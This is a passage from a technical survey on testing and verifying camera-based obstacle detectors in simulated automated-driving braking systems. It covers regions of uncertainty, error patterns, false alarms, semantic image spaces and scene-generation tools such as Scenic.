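The coarsest sweep tries only 0, 15 and 30 m/s. The radar can keep the car safe at the first two speeds, and no detector can at the third. Both maps therefore look the same, and an analyst would conclude that the detector never matters. The middle sweep finds the region only at 20 m/s, so it shows only that the edges are somewhere between 15 and 25 m/s. The finest sweep gets the region's size right but takes 3,782 simulations, because it runs every start with both detectors.

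Coverage measures describe how thorough a sweep was. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification* (2017) lists several, including dispersion, which indicates the size of the largest unexplored areas. In the coarsest sweep, the region is 8 m/s wide and fits inside the 15 m/s gaps between speeds. We can use dispersion to limit how large an undiscovered region could be, but not to determine whether one exists.

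In the worked example, starting further away never makes the outcome worse, so the analyst could find the boundary at each speed with a few well-chosen runs. This may not hold for a controller that switches modes. Such a controller may react late at a certain combination of speed and distance, so that the car crashes from 43 metres but not from 40 or 46. A sweep that tests 40 and 46 metres but nothing in between will miss the crash and mark 43 metres as safe.

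If the sweep misses a pocket of failures in the perfect detector's map, the region will include starts from which the car crashes even with perfect detection, and the analyst may blame the network for a fault in the controller. If the sweep misses a pocket of failures in the always-wrong detector's map, the region will leave out starts where the network matters, and the search for errors will not cover them.

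The second mistake is worse for safety. In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues at NVIDIA (2022) make the same distinction for zones around a car in which a detector must work well. A zone is complete if it contains every obstacle that affects safety, and sound if it contains no others. They treat completeness as essential and soundness as desirable, because an unsound zone only makes the test stricter than necessary. For a sampled region, this suggests including any starting situation for which the simulations are inconclusive.

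One can also prove what happens between the sampled points. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a braking benchmark with the same range of speeds and distances as the worked example. They divided the map into 10,000 cells, each 0.3 m/s by 0.6 metres. They simulated 5,000 combinations of starting state and image variation per cell, and marked a cell as unsafe if any run from it ended in a collision. For the remaining cells, they calculated bounds on every state the car could reach, and called a cell safe only if the bounds ruled out a collision.

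The searches found 3,464 unsafe cells, and the proofs showed that the other 6,536 were safe. Sampling had therefore missed no unsafe cell. This is encouraging for anyone who can only sample, although the sampling here was very dense, with tens of millions of runs. The proofs took most of the 1,043 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time. They apply to greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels from a generative model that stands in for the camera. In a colour version, 1,825 cells remained undecided, nearly all because the analysis had not yet reached them. Both maps show the car with a real network, so they correspond to neither U⁺ nor U⁻. The same method could in principle compute U⁺ and U⁻ more easily, because it would not need images.

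In a proof, a grid that is too coarse leaves cells undecided, which the analyst can see, whereas sampling that is too sparse produces a map that looks finished. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) used a coarse grid for a taxiing aircraft to save time. The approximation became less accurate, and the existing method could no longer prove that the aircraft stayed on the taxiway, though the paper's improved method could.

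### How the brakes, controller and radar shape the region

In the worked example, a car travelling at 25 mph needs only 18 metres to stop, so it can wait for the radar to detect the obstacle. In the Simulink study, a start at 25 mph from 40 metres is in the region where the detector decides whether the car is safe, and the simulated car collided from there when the network missed the obstacle. Yet a car can stop from 25 mph within the radar's 30-metre range by braking at a constant rate of only about 2.1 m/s², or 2.6 m/s² after a half-second delay. If the study's car had braked at 6 m/s² after the same delay, its region would have begun at about 36 mph.

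Another result in the study also suggests weak or late braking. From a distance of 4.88 metres, where the controller doesn't use the network, the simulated car collides at starting speeds from 4 to 40 mph. Stopping from 4 mph in that distance takes only very gentle braking, about 0.33 m/s². Dreossi and colleagues give no braking rate for the car, so it isn't clear whether the brakes are weak or the controller uses them too late. The 2017 version cites a braking algorithm developed for commercial vehicles, which may be part of the explanation. The region in the third map is specific to this simulated vehicle and doesn't show the situations in which cars in general depend on their cameras.

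Recomputing the worked example with other values shows how far the region can move. The row for 8 m/s² uses the braking rate that *MTBF Model for AVs* assumes for a car approaching a stationary vehicle, also after half a second. The figure of 3.5 m/s² comes from Topan and colleagues, who use it as the upper limit for braking in response to an obstacle that isn't there. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as before:

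| Car | Speeds in the region (m/s) | Safe with perfect detector | Safe with always-wrong detector | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 15.6–23.6 | 48% | 41% | 7% |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 17.5–26.7 | 54% | 46% | 8% |
| Brakes at 3.5 m/s² | 12.4–18.5 | 38% | 33% | 5% |
| Brakes at 2.5 m/s² | 10.6–15.8 | 33% | 28% | 5% |
| Delay of 1 s | 13.3–21.1 | 41% | 34% | 7% |
| Radar range of 40 m | 18.6–23.6 | 48% | 45% | 3% |
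| No radar | 0–23.6 | 48% | 0% | 48% |

With brakes of 2.5 m/s², a start at 25 mph from 40 metres is in the region, as it is in the study. This car's region overlaps the original one only in a very small area at about 15.7 m/s and 59 metres, so testing the car with weaker brakes on the original region would cover almost entirely the wrong situations.

Weaker brakes also make the region smaller, even though they make the car more dangerous. With brakes of 2.5 m/s², the car comes too close from starts in two thirds of the map whatever the detector reports, so the detector decides the outcome for fewer starts, and with no brakes the region would be empty. The size of the region therefore doesn't measure safety, and an engineer who wants to make it smaller should check which of the two validity domains has changed. A longer radar range is an improvement because it enlarges U⁻ without changing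 U⁺.

A carmaker that fits different brakes or updates the controller has to compute the region again, even if the network is the same. The images may change less than the region does. In every row with a 30-metre radar, the region includes distances from just over 30 up to 60 metres. A car 45 metres ahead looks the same in a still picture at 12 m/s as at 20 m/s, but missing it may cause a collision at only one of those speeds.

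Akinwande and colleagues publish their vehicle's constants, so we can also separate the effect of the brakes from that of the detector in their benchmark. Their car slows at 2.53 m/s² with no braking command and at 7.93 m/s² with a full one. Even with full braking from the first moment, it would hit the obstacle from about 32% of the map, which accounts for roughly nine tenths of the area they marked as unsafe. With no braking command, it would hit the obstacle from about 61% of the map.

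The network in this benchmark outputs a distance instead of a label, so "always wrong" has no single meaning. However, no error can lead to less braking than sending no brake command, so the detector can decide the outcome in at most about 30% of the map. The benchmark car has no radar, and this share is around four times that in the worked example, where radar covers the last 30 metres.

Topan and colleagues prefer a zone that doesn't depend on the car's controller, because carmakers usually test subsystems separately and combine the results. They work backwards from collisions to find all the positions and speeds from which two vehicles could collide, allowing for any steering and braking within stated limits. A new controller doesn't change the zone as long as it respects those limits. But the zone also contains obstacles that the actual car would never hit, so the detector has to pass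 a stricter test than the car needs. Dreossi and colleagues' region avoids this problem but is valid only for the car in the simulation. That suits a carmaker testing one model, but a supplier that sells the same detector to several carmakers may prefer the larger zone.

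## Intermittent errors, false alarms and other cases the two extremes miss

A real network labels some frames correctly and others wrongly. If the camera takes 22 frames during an approach, there are 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible patterns of correct and wrong labels. The region of uncertainty comes from simulating only two of them, all correct and all wrong. The subtraction then discards every start from which the car is safe in both simulations, on the assumption that it is also safe with any other pattern.

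*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* describes the region as containing every situation in which a malfunctioning detector could cause a failure. That is true only if the assumption holds, and on this the paper says only that U⁺ is "expected" to contain U⁻. Even proving that would not be enough, because it would show only that a start that is safe when none of the detector's answers are correct is also safe when all of them are. The car might still crash when only some are correct.

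The subtraction needs a stronger condition, monotonicity: one more correct answer never makes the run worse. Write an error pattern as e = (e₁, …, eₙ), where eᵢ is 1 if the i-th answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The condition is then

if e ≤ e′ in every position and the car is safe with e′, it is safe with e.

Starting from (1, …, 1), an analyst can reach any other pattern by correcting one error at a time. If the car is safe with the always-wrong detector and no correction makes it unsafe, it is safe with every pattern.

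The worked example meets this condition as long as the stationary car is in view throughout. The controller brakes fully at the first report and doesn't release the brakes, so only the time of the first correct report matters, and braking earlier never brings the moving car closer to the stationary one. More complex controllers can violate the condition.

### When a correct answer does harm

Suppose engineers add a long-range radar to the car in the worked example. It covers the full 60 metres but also picks up bridges and road signs, so the controller normally ignores it. If the camera reports nothing for five frames in a row while this radar has an echo, the controller treats the camera as blocked by dirt and brakes for the echo. It also acts on camera reports only after three in a row, to avoid braking for a single false label. The original radar still triggers full braking at 30 metres.

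At 20 m/s from 60 metres, with 30 frames a second, the outcomes are:

| Camera's answers | Controller orders braking at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 58.7 m | Stops 15.3 m short |
| All wrong | 57.3 m | Stops 14.0 m short |
| Right, wrong, repeating | 30 m | Hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s |
| Right, right, wrong, repeating | 30 m | Hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s |

A flickering camera never gives three reports in a row or misses five in a row, so neither rule applies. In this design, one validity domain lies entirely inside the other, and the starting state is safe at both extremes. The subtraction therefore removes that state, even though a detector that is right two thirds of the time causes a crash from it.

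Braking in stages can also violate the condition. In *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) studied a related assumption, that starting further away or driving more slowly never makes a car less safe. In one of their counterexamples, the car moves in one-second steps and brakes only during steps when the detector reports the obstacle. It brakes at 3 m/s² beyond 11 metres and at 10 m/s² closer in. If the detector has a 50% chance of reporting the obstacle at each step, a car that starts 20 metres away avoids a collision 50% of the time at 9 m/s but only 34% of the time at 8 m/s, because the faster car reaches the strong-braking zone one step earlier.

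Under the same braking rule, an extra correct report can cause a crash. Suppose the car starts at 9 m/s, 28 metres from the obstacle, and the detector reports the obstacle only at the third step. The car is then 10 metres away, brakes hard and stops 1 metre short. If the detector also reports the obstacle at the first step, the car slows to 6 m/s and is still 13 metres away at the third. It then brakes gently and, without further reports, hits the obstacle at 3 m/s. This starting state remains in the region because the car also crashes from it with an always-wrong detector. The subtraction gives a wrong result only where the always-wrong detector is safe, as with the long-range radar.

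How often such reversals occur depends on the controller. Cleaveland and colleagues checked 17 pairs of neighbouring states in a small braking model, under every way of resolving the choices the model left open. In 15 pairs, the state they had assumed to be safer was always safer. In the other two, this held in only 50% and 66% of cases, probably because those states lay near the thresholds at which the controller changes its braking. These results concern distance and speed, not the detector's outputs, but thresholds are a sensible place to look for both kinds of reversal.

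### How many frames the detector can miss

In the worked example, a sensor on a car travelling at 20 m/s must report the obstacle by the time it is D(20) = 45.3 metres away. The camera can show the obstacle from 60 metres. The car covers the 14.7 metres between those points in 0.73 seconds, and the camera takes 22 frames in that time. Missing one frame is harmless because the car travels only 0.67 of the 14.7 metres per frame. Missing 21 frames is also harmless if the detector gets the remaining one right.

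The time available shrinks quickly as speed rises:

| Speed | Sensor must report by | Time from 60 m | Frames | Chance of missing all, if each miss is an independent 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 m/s | 34.6 m | 1.50 s | 44 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 20 m/s | 45.3 m | 0.73 s | 22 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 22 m/s | 53.3 m | 0.30 s | 9 | 0.2% |
| 23 m/s | 57.6 m | 0.11 s | 3 | 12.5% |

All four starting points are in the region, but a single wrong label matters far more at 23 m/s than at 17 m/s. The region marks where some pattern of errors causes a violation, but doesn't show how long that pattern has to last.

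These figures also depend on the controller continuing to brake after a single report. If it braked only in frames where the detector reported the obstacle, missing every other frame would halve the braking rate until the radar took over. Starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s, the car would then hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s, whereas with a perfect detector it would stop 6.7 metres short. The braking controllers in both studies by Cleaveland's group work frame by frame in this way.

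### Why misses come in runs

The chance of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for a detector that misses half of all frames assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame, which is rarely true on a road. Between two frames the car moves 0.67 metres, so the obstacle looks about 1% larger, while its colour, the light and the background are almost unchanged. A trained network normally produces the same output for the same image, so if it misses a dark car against a dark hedge in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

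Suppose one stationary car in a hundred is of a kind the network never recognises, and the network misses each of the others in 49.5% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The overall miss rate is still 50%, but the chance of missing all 22 frames is now about 1%, roughly 40,000 times higher than before. A test set of separate photographs cannot distinguish these two detectors, because it measures only the miss rate per frame.

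Voting also helps less when misses are correlated. The 2021 braking system passes on a detection only if at least two of the last three frames contain one. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, this reduces the miss rate to 2.8%. If the three frames always succeed or fail together, the rate stays at 10%. Cleaveland and colleagues expected the weather and similar car positions to cause correlation, so in their model the chance of detection depends on the detector's last three outputs as well as the distance. In the CARLA driving simulator, the car collided in 20 of 300 runs that started at 160 metres and 20 m/s.

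Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked out how many misses one car could tolerate. Its detector uses a laser scanner at 10 frames a second, and a tracking program keeps each object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. They found through physical calculations and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking was 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash into a stopped car therefore takes at least 14 misses, not necessarily consecutive. They call the combination of a driving scenario and such a pattern of errors a hazardous misperception pattern. This one is cautious because it includes some harmless runs, such as one with two separate groups of nine misses. It also respects monotonicity by construction, because adding a miss never takes a run out of the pattern.

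The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of frames from crowded scenes. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in one approach is at most about 1 in 10,000, after allowing for sampling error. Crowded scenes account for most of that estimate, even though the detector did no worse in them, because only 67 such frames were available and the allowance for error was therefore large.

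Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat errors as independent for typical cars and when rain or snow causes the errors. They reject this assumption for unusual cars and for surfaces that reflect the laser badly, where one miss makes further misses likely. If the detector failed throughout on one stopped car in a thousand, the chance of a dangerous pattern would be ten times their limit.

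Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, returned to a simpler model in which the chance of detection depends only on the current state, in practice the distance. They estimated this chance by running the YOLO11 network on 181,000 simulated camera frames, and added margins for limited data and for variation within each distance band. In 500 separate braking runs from 50 metres at 20 m/s, the car crashed 330 times. The model's predicted range for the crash rate contained the observed rate at every band width they tried.

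That is good evidence for the margins but weak evidence that misses are independent in traffic. Every run used the same red Toyota Prius as the obstacle, so the data could not show whether the network always recognises some cars and never recognises others.

### False alarms and the car behind

While a stationary car is in view, the only possible wrong label is "no car", so the always-wrong detector never raises a false alarm. This changes if the map extends beyond 60 metres. Suppose the car in the worked example starts 90 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The obstacle is not yet visible to the camera, so the correct label is "no car" and the always-wrong detector reports "car". The car brakes at once and stops with 47 metres to spare. The car is also safe with a perfect detector, so the subtraction removes this starting point. But if a detector correctly reports nothing until 60 metres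 and then misses the obstacle until the radar detects it, the car hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s.

Even the simplest controller therefore breaks monotonicity if an early false alarm can make up for later misses. For a requirement about the obstacle ahead, the analyst should replace the always-wrong detector with one that always outputs "no car". The worked example already uses such a detector to calculate that the region covers 17% of a 120-metre map.

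Only false alarms can violate a requirement that limits automatic braking on a clear road, so a perfect detector satisfies it at every speed. If the controller brakes on the camera's report alone, a detector that always reports a car violates the requirement whenever the vehicle is moving. The region then includes every speed on every empty road, so the subtraction doesn't narrow the search.

At 30 frames a second, the camera captures 108,000 frames an hour. If one false alarm is enough to trigger full braking, a detector with one false alarm per 100,000 frames causes roughly one emergency stop an hour. Requiring three detections in a row before braking adds only 1.3 metres to the stopping distance at 20 m/s and removes nearly all isolated false alarms, but it does not help with a photograph of a car on a billboard, which stays in view for many frames.

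*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2021) includes the car behind in the requirement. In its simulation, a broken-down car and traffic cones block the road. A network finds the cones and uses their size in the image to estimate how far away they are. The braking car must stop before the cones, but not so abruptly that the car behind hits it. The driver behind knows exactly where the cones are and brakes optimally for them, but presumably doesn't expect the car in front to stop early.

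If the estimated distance d̂ is greater than p₁, the controller slows the car to p₂, whatever the exact value of d̂. Below p₁, it brakes at v²/(2d̂), the constant rate that would stop the car in exactly the distance d̂. If the cones are 50 metres away and the network estimates 25, the car brakes twice as hard as it needs to.

The first settings, p₁ = 25 metres and p₂ = 7.02 m/s, led to crashes. The network sometimes reported that the cones were less than 25 metres away when they were much further, so the car braked hard and the car behind ran into it. Ghosh and colleagues used these failures to model the network's errors and choose new settings. A few crashes remained, all with a broken-down car similar in colour to the cones. After another revision, with p₁ = 16.5 metres and p₂ = 7.6 m/s, their search found no more crashes. They changed only the controller, so the network still made the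 same errors, but the car no longer braked hard because of them.

No single detector represents the worst case for such a two-part requirement. The analyst can check the gap ahead with a detector that always outputs "no car" and the gap behind with one that always outputs "car", and exclude a starting state from the region only if it passes both checks. Even this may not be enough, because a driver behind may cope worse with repeated braking and releasing than with one steady stop.

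### Detectors that report a distance

Dreossi and colleagues describe their algorithm for detectors with two labels, where a wrong answer can only be the other label. A detector that should report a distance of 40 metres could instead report 39, 80 or nothing. The obvious worst case is an infinite distance for the gap ahead and the shortest distance the network might report for the gap behind. Ghosh and colleagues use an infinite distance to represent cones that the network fails to detect.

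Simulating one run with every reading as high as possible and another with every reading as low as possible may not reveal the worst effects of the readings in between. Suppose the controller calculates the closing speed from successive distances. If every reading is 1 metre too high, the speed is exactly right, but if the readings are alternately 1 metre too high and 1 metre too low, each calculated speed is wrong by 2 metres per thirtieth of a second, or 60 m/s. Salay and colleagues describe a similar danger at junctions, where repeated errors in an oncoming car's position give a wrong speed and lead the automated car to turn in front of it.

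The controller in the cone study avoids this problem because it receives the exact speed separately. The study's error model gives a range of possible readings for each true distance, but Ghosh and colleagues fitted those ranges to runs that had ended in a violation. At distances where they had no such data, the model assumes that the network makes no error.

### Requirements that span several frames

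The deadline at 20 m/s can be written in signal temporal logic. If "detected" is true in frames where the network reports the obstacle, the requirement is

G (obstacle comes within 60 m ⇒ F[0, 0.73] detected)

For a controller that waits for three reports in a row, the last part becomes F[0, 0.66] G[0, 0.07] detected, which requires a short unbroken stretch of detection before the deadline. Both formulas apply only at 20 m/s. At 23 m/s, the first deadline drops to 0.11 seconds.

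With several road users in view, a formula also has to refer to each one across frames and to its position in the image. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed spatio-temporal perception logic for this purpose because they considered frame-by-frame scores inadequate for a detector inside a vehicle. A program can check recorded data against a large class of its formulas in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the recording. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor that checks detection and tracking programs while they run, against requirements written in a related language, timed quality temporal logic.

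Some of these checks don't need labeled images. For example, a car in the middle of the picture should not disappear for one frame and then return. This check catches flicker, but a network that misses the car in every frame still passes because its output is consistent. In the worked example, missing the car in every frame is the error that causes a crash.

### Testing starts outside the region

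Salay and colleagues suggest injecting random errors into simulated drives and counting the crashes. The same technique can test the assumption behind the subtraction. The analyst takes starts that were safe at both extremes, replaces the detector with a random sequence of outputs, which requires no images, and checks each run against the requirement. If a run fails, the analyst returns its start to the region, along with neighbouring starts until further runs from them pass.

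The choice of random error patterns affects whether testing finds a crash. In the example with the long-range radar, a detector with an independent 50% chance of error in each frame causes a crash in about one run in ten. At a more realistic 10%, crashes occur only two or three times in a million runs, so a test at the network's measured error rate would almost certainly miss the problem. A better test would cover the full range of error rates, include long runs of misses, regular flicker and false alarms, and concentrate on runs that start near the controller's thresholds. A falsification tool such as Breach could also treat the detector's outputs as one more input and search for the worst sequence.

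For a simple model, the analyst can derive a region without assuming monotonicity. A state is safe if it meets the requirement now and both possible next states, one for each label, are also safe. The analyst works backwards from the end of the run to find the starting states that are safe under every sequence of labels, then subtracts them from U⁺ to get the region. The computation grows with the number of states and time steps instead of doubling with every frame. Each state must include whatever the controller stores, such as how many frames in a row the camera has missed.

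This stricter calculation is most useful to anyone who wants to move from falsification to proof, as Dreossi and colleagues planned to do. An analyst who wrongly leaves out a start when searching for errors may miss a failure, but one who leaves it out of a proof would declare an unsafe car safe.

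## Turning driving situations into images the network can be tested on

The region of uncertainty is a set of speeds and distances, but the network's input is a picture of 1000 by 600 pixels. To look for errors, the analyst needs pictures of a car at the distances in the region. A still picture doesn't show speed, so in the worked example the pictures have to cover every distance from just over 30 to 60 metres. The analyst still has to keep the speeds for later simulations. A picture taken at 35 metres belongs to the region only if the car is travelling at between 15.6 and 17.1 m/s, while one taken at 60 metres belongs at any speed from 15.6 to 23.6 m/s.

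### Two maps between pictures and scenes

Dreossi and colleagues connect distances to pictures with two functions. Let A be a set of scene descriptions, each consisting of a few numbers, and let X̃ be the set of pictures that match them, a tiny part of the set X of all possible pictures. The abstraction function α: X̃ → A maps a picture to its description, and the concretisation function γ: A → X̃ maps a description to a picture.

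Later papers call A the semantic space because its coordinates (position, distance, light) have a meaning on the road, unlike a single pixel value. The renderer is the simulator, image editor or generative model that carries out γ.

The search for errors relies mainly on γ. The analyst picks a point in A, renders it, runs the network on the picture and compares the output with the correct label. No one has to label the picture by hand, because the program placed the car in it.

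Going from pictures to descriptions is harder. Dreossi and colleagues define α as injective, which means two different pictures never have the same description. This can hold for pictures that one program makes from one background and one car. It fails for ordinary photographs, because a photograph of a red car and one of a blue car in the same place have the same description: the same position, distance and brightness. A photograph doesn't come with its coordinates either, so somebody has to measure or label them.

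### The cube of desert-road pictures

The published example has a single car on a two-lane road through a desert. A is the unit cube [0,1]³, whose axes are the car's lateral position, its distance from the camera and the brightness of the picture. In the image γ(0,0,0), the car is on the left, close and in dim light. In γ(1,0,0) it has moved to the right, and in γ(1,1,1) it is on the right, far away and in bright light.

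The user wrote the link between metres and the distance axis by hand. The paper doesn't give a formula for it, but it does pair four distances with coordinates: 40 metres with 0.2, 45 with 0.225, 56 with 0.28, and 4.88 with 0.0244. In each case the coordinate is the distance divided by 200, so the axis runs from 0 to 200 metres. The last column below is an estimate of how wide a 1.8-metre car would look in a picture 1,000 pixels wide, if the camera's field of view is 50 degrees:

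| Distance (m) | Coordinate | Width of the car (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.88 | 0.0244 | 395 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 64 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 48 |
| 45 | 0.225 | 43 |
| 56 | 0.28 | 34 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 32 |
| 200 | 1 | 10 |

The distances from 30 to 60 metres become the coordinates from 0.15 to 0.30. For the worked example, the constraint on the network's input is therefore the set of pictures

{ γ(a₁, a₂, a₃) : 0 ≤ a₁ ≤ 1, 0.15 ≤ a₂ ≤ 0.30, 0 ≤ a₃ ≤ 1 }

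This slice makes up 15% of the cube. Dreossi and colleagues spread 1,000 sample points evenly over the whole cube, so about 150 of them fall in the slice. Roughly another 150 show a car closer than 30 metres, where the controller relies on the radar, and the other 700 show one between 60 and 200 metres away, beyond the edge of the speed-distance map. Putting all 1,000 points in the slice would cover it nearly seven times as densely for the same amount of computing. The slice is thinner still at a known speed. At 20 m/s, it runs from 0.227 to 0.30 and contains about 73 of the original points.

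The slice is accurate only if the handwritten link is accurate. If the program draws every car 20% too small, the picture for 40 metres shows a car as it would look at 50 metres, and the slice for 30 to 60 metres contains pictures that match distances of 37.5 to 75 metres. The analyst would never test the network on a car that looks 35 metres away, and the results would not reveal the gap. Comparing a few rendered cars with photographs taken at measured distances would catch the mistake.

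Lateral position is an axis of the cube but not of the braking simulation, so the slice includes every value of a₁. When a₁ is near 0 or 1, the car is in one of the two lanes. A stationary car entirely in the other lane is no reason to brake, so the network can miss it without harm. Including such pictures wastes some effort, and an analyst who wants to leave them out can add lateral position to the simulation and recompute the region.

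For the experiment with the cow, Dreossi and colleagues built a different cube. Its axes are the cow's sideways position (up to 4 metres either way), the cow's rotation and the strength of the red in the picture. Distance is not an axis, so they could not have applied a region stated in speeds and distances to this cube. They did not compute such a region for this experiment, and tested the complete system directly. To use a region, an analyst has to include its visible variables among the cube's axes.

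### Similar scenes, similar outputs

With a semantic space, it is possible to define a kind of robustness that doesn't depend on counting pixel changes. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia and colleagues call it semantic robustness. Write R for the renderer and f for the network. The network is semantically robust if, for all scenes s and s′,

s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

so that similar scenes lead to similar outputs. The corresponding definition for pixels compares two pictures directly:

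μ(x − x′) < β ⇒ f(x) ≈ f(x′)

where μ measures the size of the pixel change and β is the limit.

Neither property implies the other. With the camera assumed above, moving a car 10 centimetres sideways at a distance of 40 metres shifts it by less than 3 pixels in the image. The two scenes are almost identical, but a pixel that goes from pale sand to dark bodywork can change by 100 steps or more out of 255. A guarantee that allows each pixel to change by 8 steps doesn't cover this. Conversely, semantic robustness in the cube doesn't protect against faint noise designed to fool the network, because such noise doesn't correspond to a change in any of the cube's coordinates.

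Seshia and colleagues do not specify what counts as a similar scene. The choice matters because a step of 0.05 on the distance axis is 10 metres, a third of the interval from 30 to 60 metres, while the same step in brightness may be barely visible.

The property can also be too strict for a detector with two labels. In the worked example, the perfect detector reports a car at 59.9 metres and nothing at 60.1 metres. The two scenes are nearly identical but have different correct labels, so the perfect detector isn't semantically robust across the whole cube.

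The definition is also too weak, because a network that misses every car in the cube gives the same output everywhere and so satisfies it. Every picture in the slice contains a car, so the analyst can check whether the network detects the car, not just whether its output stays the same.

### What an attacker can do outside the cube

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* puts both kinds of error search in one framework. An adversarial input must belong to a set of admissible inputs, be close enough to the original, and change the network's behaviour in the way the attacker wants. Pixel attacks usually admit any picture and keep the change small, while a semantic search admits only pictures that are meaningful in the application, or measures closeness between scenes.

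The restriction makes the errors more useful to engineers. If the network misses a car in the middle of the road at 40 metres in dim light, a test driver can set up that situation on a track and a developer can add it to the training data. The error's distance coordinate also identifies the matching starting point in the braking simulation.

However, a person who wants to cause a crash isn't limited to changes along the axes. They can change any pixel if they gain access to the camera's data, or they can stick a printed pattern on the back of a parked trailer. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* proposes giving priority to meaningful changes, but it describes arbitrary ones as "worth considering with a security mind set". It also describes attacks that use a mask to restrict changes to a chosen part of the picture, which suits a printed pattern.

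A security tester can combine the two approaches by taking base pictures from the slice and searching for the smallest pixel change or patch that hides the car ahead from the network. This avoids spending time on pictures in which missing that car would do no harm. Pictures of an empty road need separate tests, because an attacker may prefer to trigger unnecessary braking.

### Edited pictures, simulators and scene languages

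The desert-road pictures are the easiest kind to make. A program takes a background, draws a car at the required size and position, and adjusts the brightness. But darkening a picture doesn't turn on the street lamps or tail lights, and the car's shadow doesn't automatically move with it. The background is also always the same, so the search can't test whether the network misses cars against other backgrounds, such as a hedge.

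A simulator computes the picture from a three-dimensional model, so the positions of the sun, the camera and everything else determine where shadows fall and which objects are hidden. It can also produce the next frame after the car has braked, which the closed loop requires. But building the model is laborious. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) collected hundreds of gigabytes of laser scans, location data and camera pictures to model one zone of a Californian test track. They turned tens of thousands of the pictures into surface textures.

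A simulator usually has far more settings than anyone wants to vary by hand. Scenic, a programming language from the Berkeley group, describes which scenes to generate. This program adapts a short one from Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, to the worked example:

```
time = Range(6, 20)
ego = Car on road
obstacle = Car ahead of ego by Range(30, 60)
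require not (obstacle in intersection)
```

The first line picks a time between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m. The next two lines place the car under test anywhere on the road and a second car 30 to 60 metres ahead of it. That range of distances is the slice of the cube, expressed in metres. The last line rejects scenes in which the second car is in an intersection. Each run of the program produces one scene, which a simulator turns into an image.

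By default, Range samples distances between 30 and 60 metres uniformly. That is reasonable for a search, but the share of sampled scenes in which the network fails is not its failure rate on real roads.

*VerifAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) is a toolkit that combines Scenic with search methods. The user either describes the semantic space in Scenic or builds it from simpler parts. For instance, a two-dimensional box for position and a one-dimensional box for heading describe a car, and an array of these describes several cars. VerifAI sends points from the space to the simulator, receives the resulting runs, checks them against a formula and stores the failures in a table. It treats the simulator as a black box, so the same search works with different simulators.

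Scenic is still in use. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, lists connections to several simulators, including CARLA and MetaDrive. *VAST* (2026) compares Scenic with the industry standard, OpenSCENARIO. OpenSCENARIO 1.x describes one exact scenario at a time, and version 2.0 added constraints, but *VAST* prefers Scenic for drawing varied scenes from probability distributions. For people who don't want to learn Scenic, *Chat2Scenic* (2026) uses a language model to write the programs from plain descriptions. An analyst would still have to read each program, because one with a range of 3 to 6 metres instead of 30 to 60 would run without error but produce the wrong test images.

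### Learning the description from real pictures

All these methods start with a description and produce a picture. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) goes from picture to description instead. It studies a network from Audi that reads a camera picture and outputs the next point the car should steer towards. The goal was to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left", but nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels.

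They trained a small second network, the input property characterizer, to recognise this property. People label training pictures by whether the road bends right, and the characterizer learns to predict the labels from the values of neurons near the end of the original network. A verifier then checks whether any combination of those values makes the characterizer output "bends right" while the original network suggests steering left. They proved the statement about steering far left on the condition that the neuron values stay within the range seen in the training data. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on.

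The proof covers the intended pictures only if the characterizer is never wrong, even on pictures it was not trained on. Cheng and colleagues drop this assumption in a statistical version. There, γ is no longer the function above but the probability that a picture has the property and the characterizer fails to recognise it. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network is also safe on the training pictures.

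That number can overstate how much the proof covers. If 5% of a camera's pictures show a car 30 to 60 metres ahead and a characterizer misses one in ten of them, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%. The proof still leaves out 10% of the pictures it is meant to cover.

Some properties could not be learned. For traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the characterizer did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a network discards information that its output doesn't depend on, so the later neurons no longer contain it. The braking network could discard the distance in the same way, because its output is only "car" or "no car", and the slice depends on that distance.

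### Generative models as renderers

*SimScale* (2025) distinguishes two ways to get realistic images without building a virtual world by hand. Video generators draw a scene from a layout of boxes and road maps, while reconstruction methods turn recorded drives into 3D models that can be viewed from new positions.

*Real2Sim* (2026) belongs to the second group. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. It models moving objects separately from the background, so a user can edit one object without changing the street. This is similar to the desert-road cube, but with a real street instead of a single background. The renderings closely match the original pictures, but in both test sequences the frames shown are among those used for training, so the match is weaker evidence that it can accurately render a car moved to a place where no camera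 recorded it.

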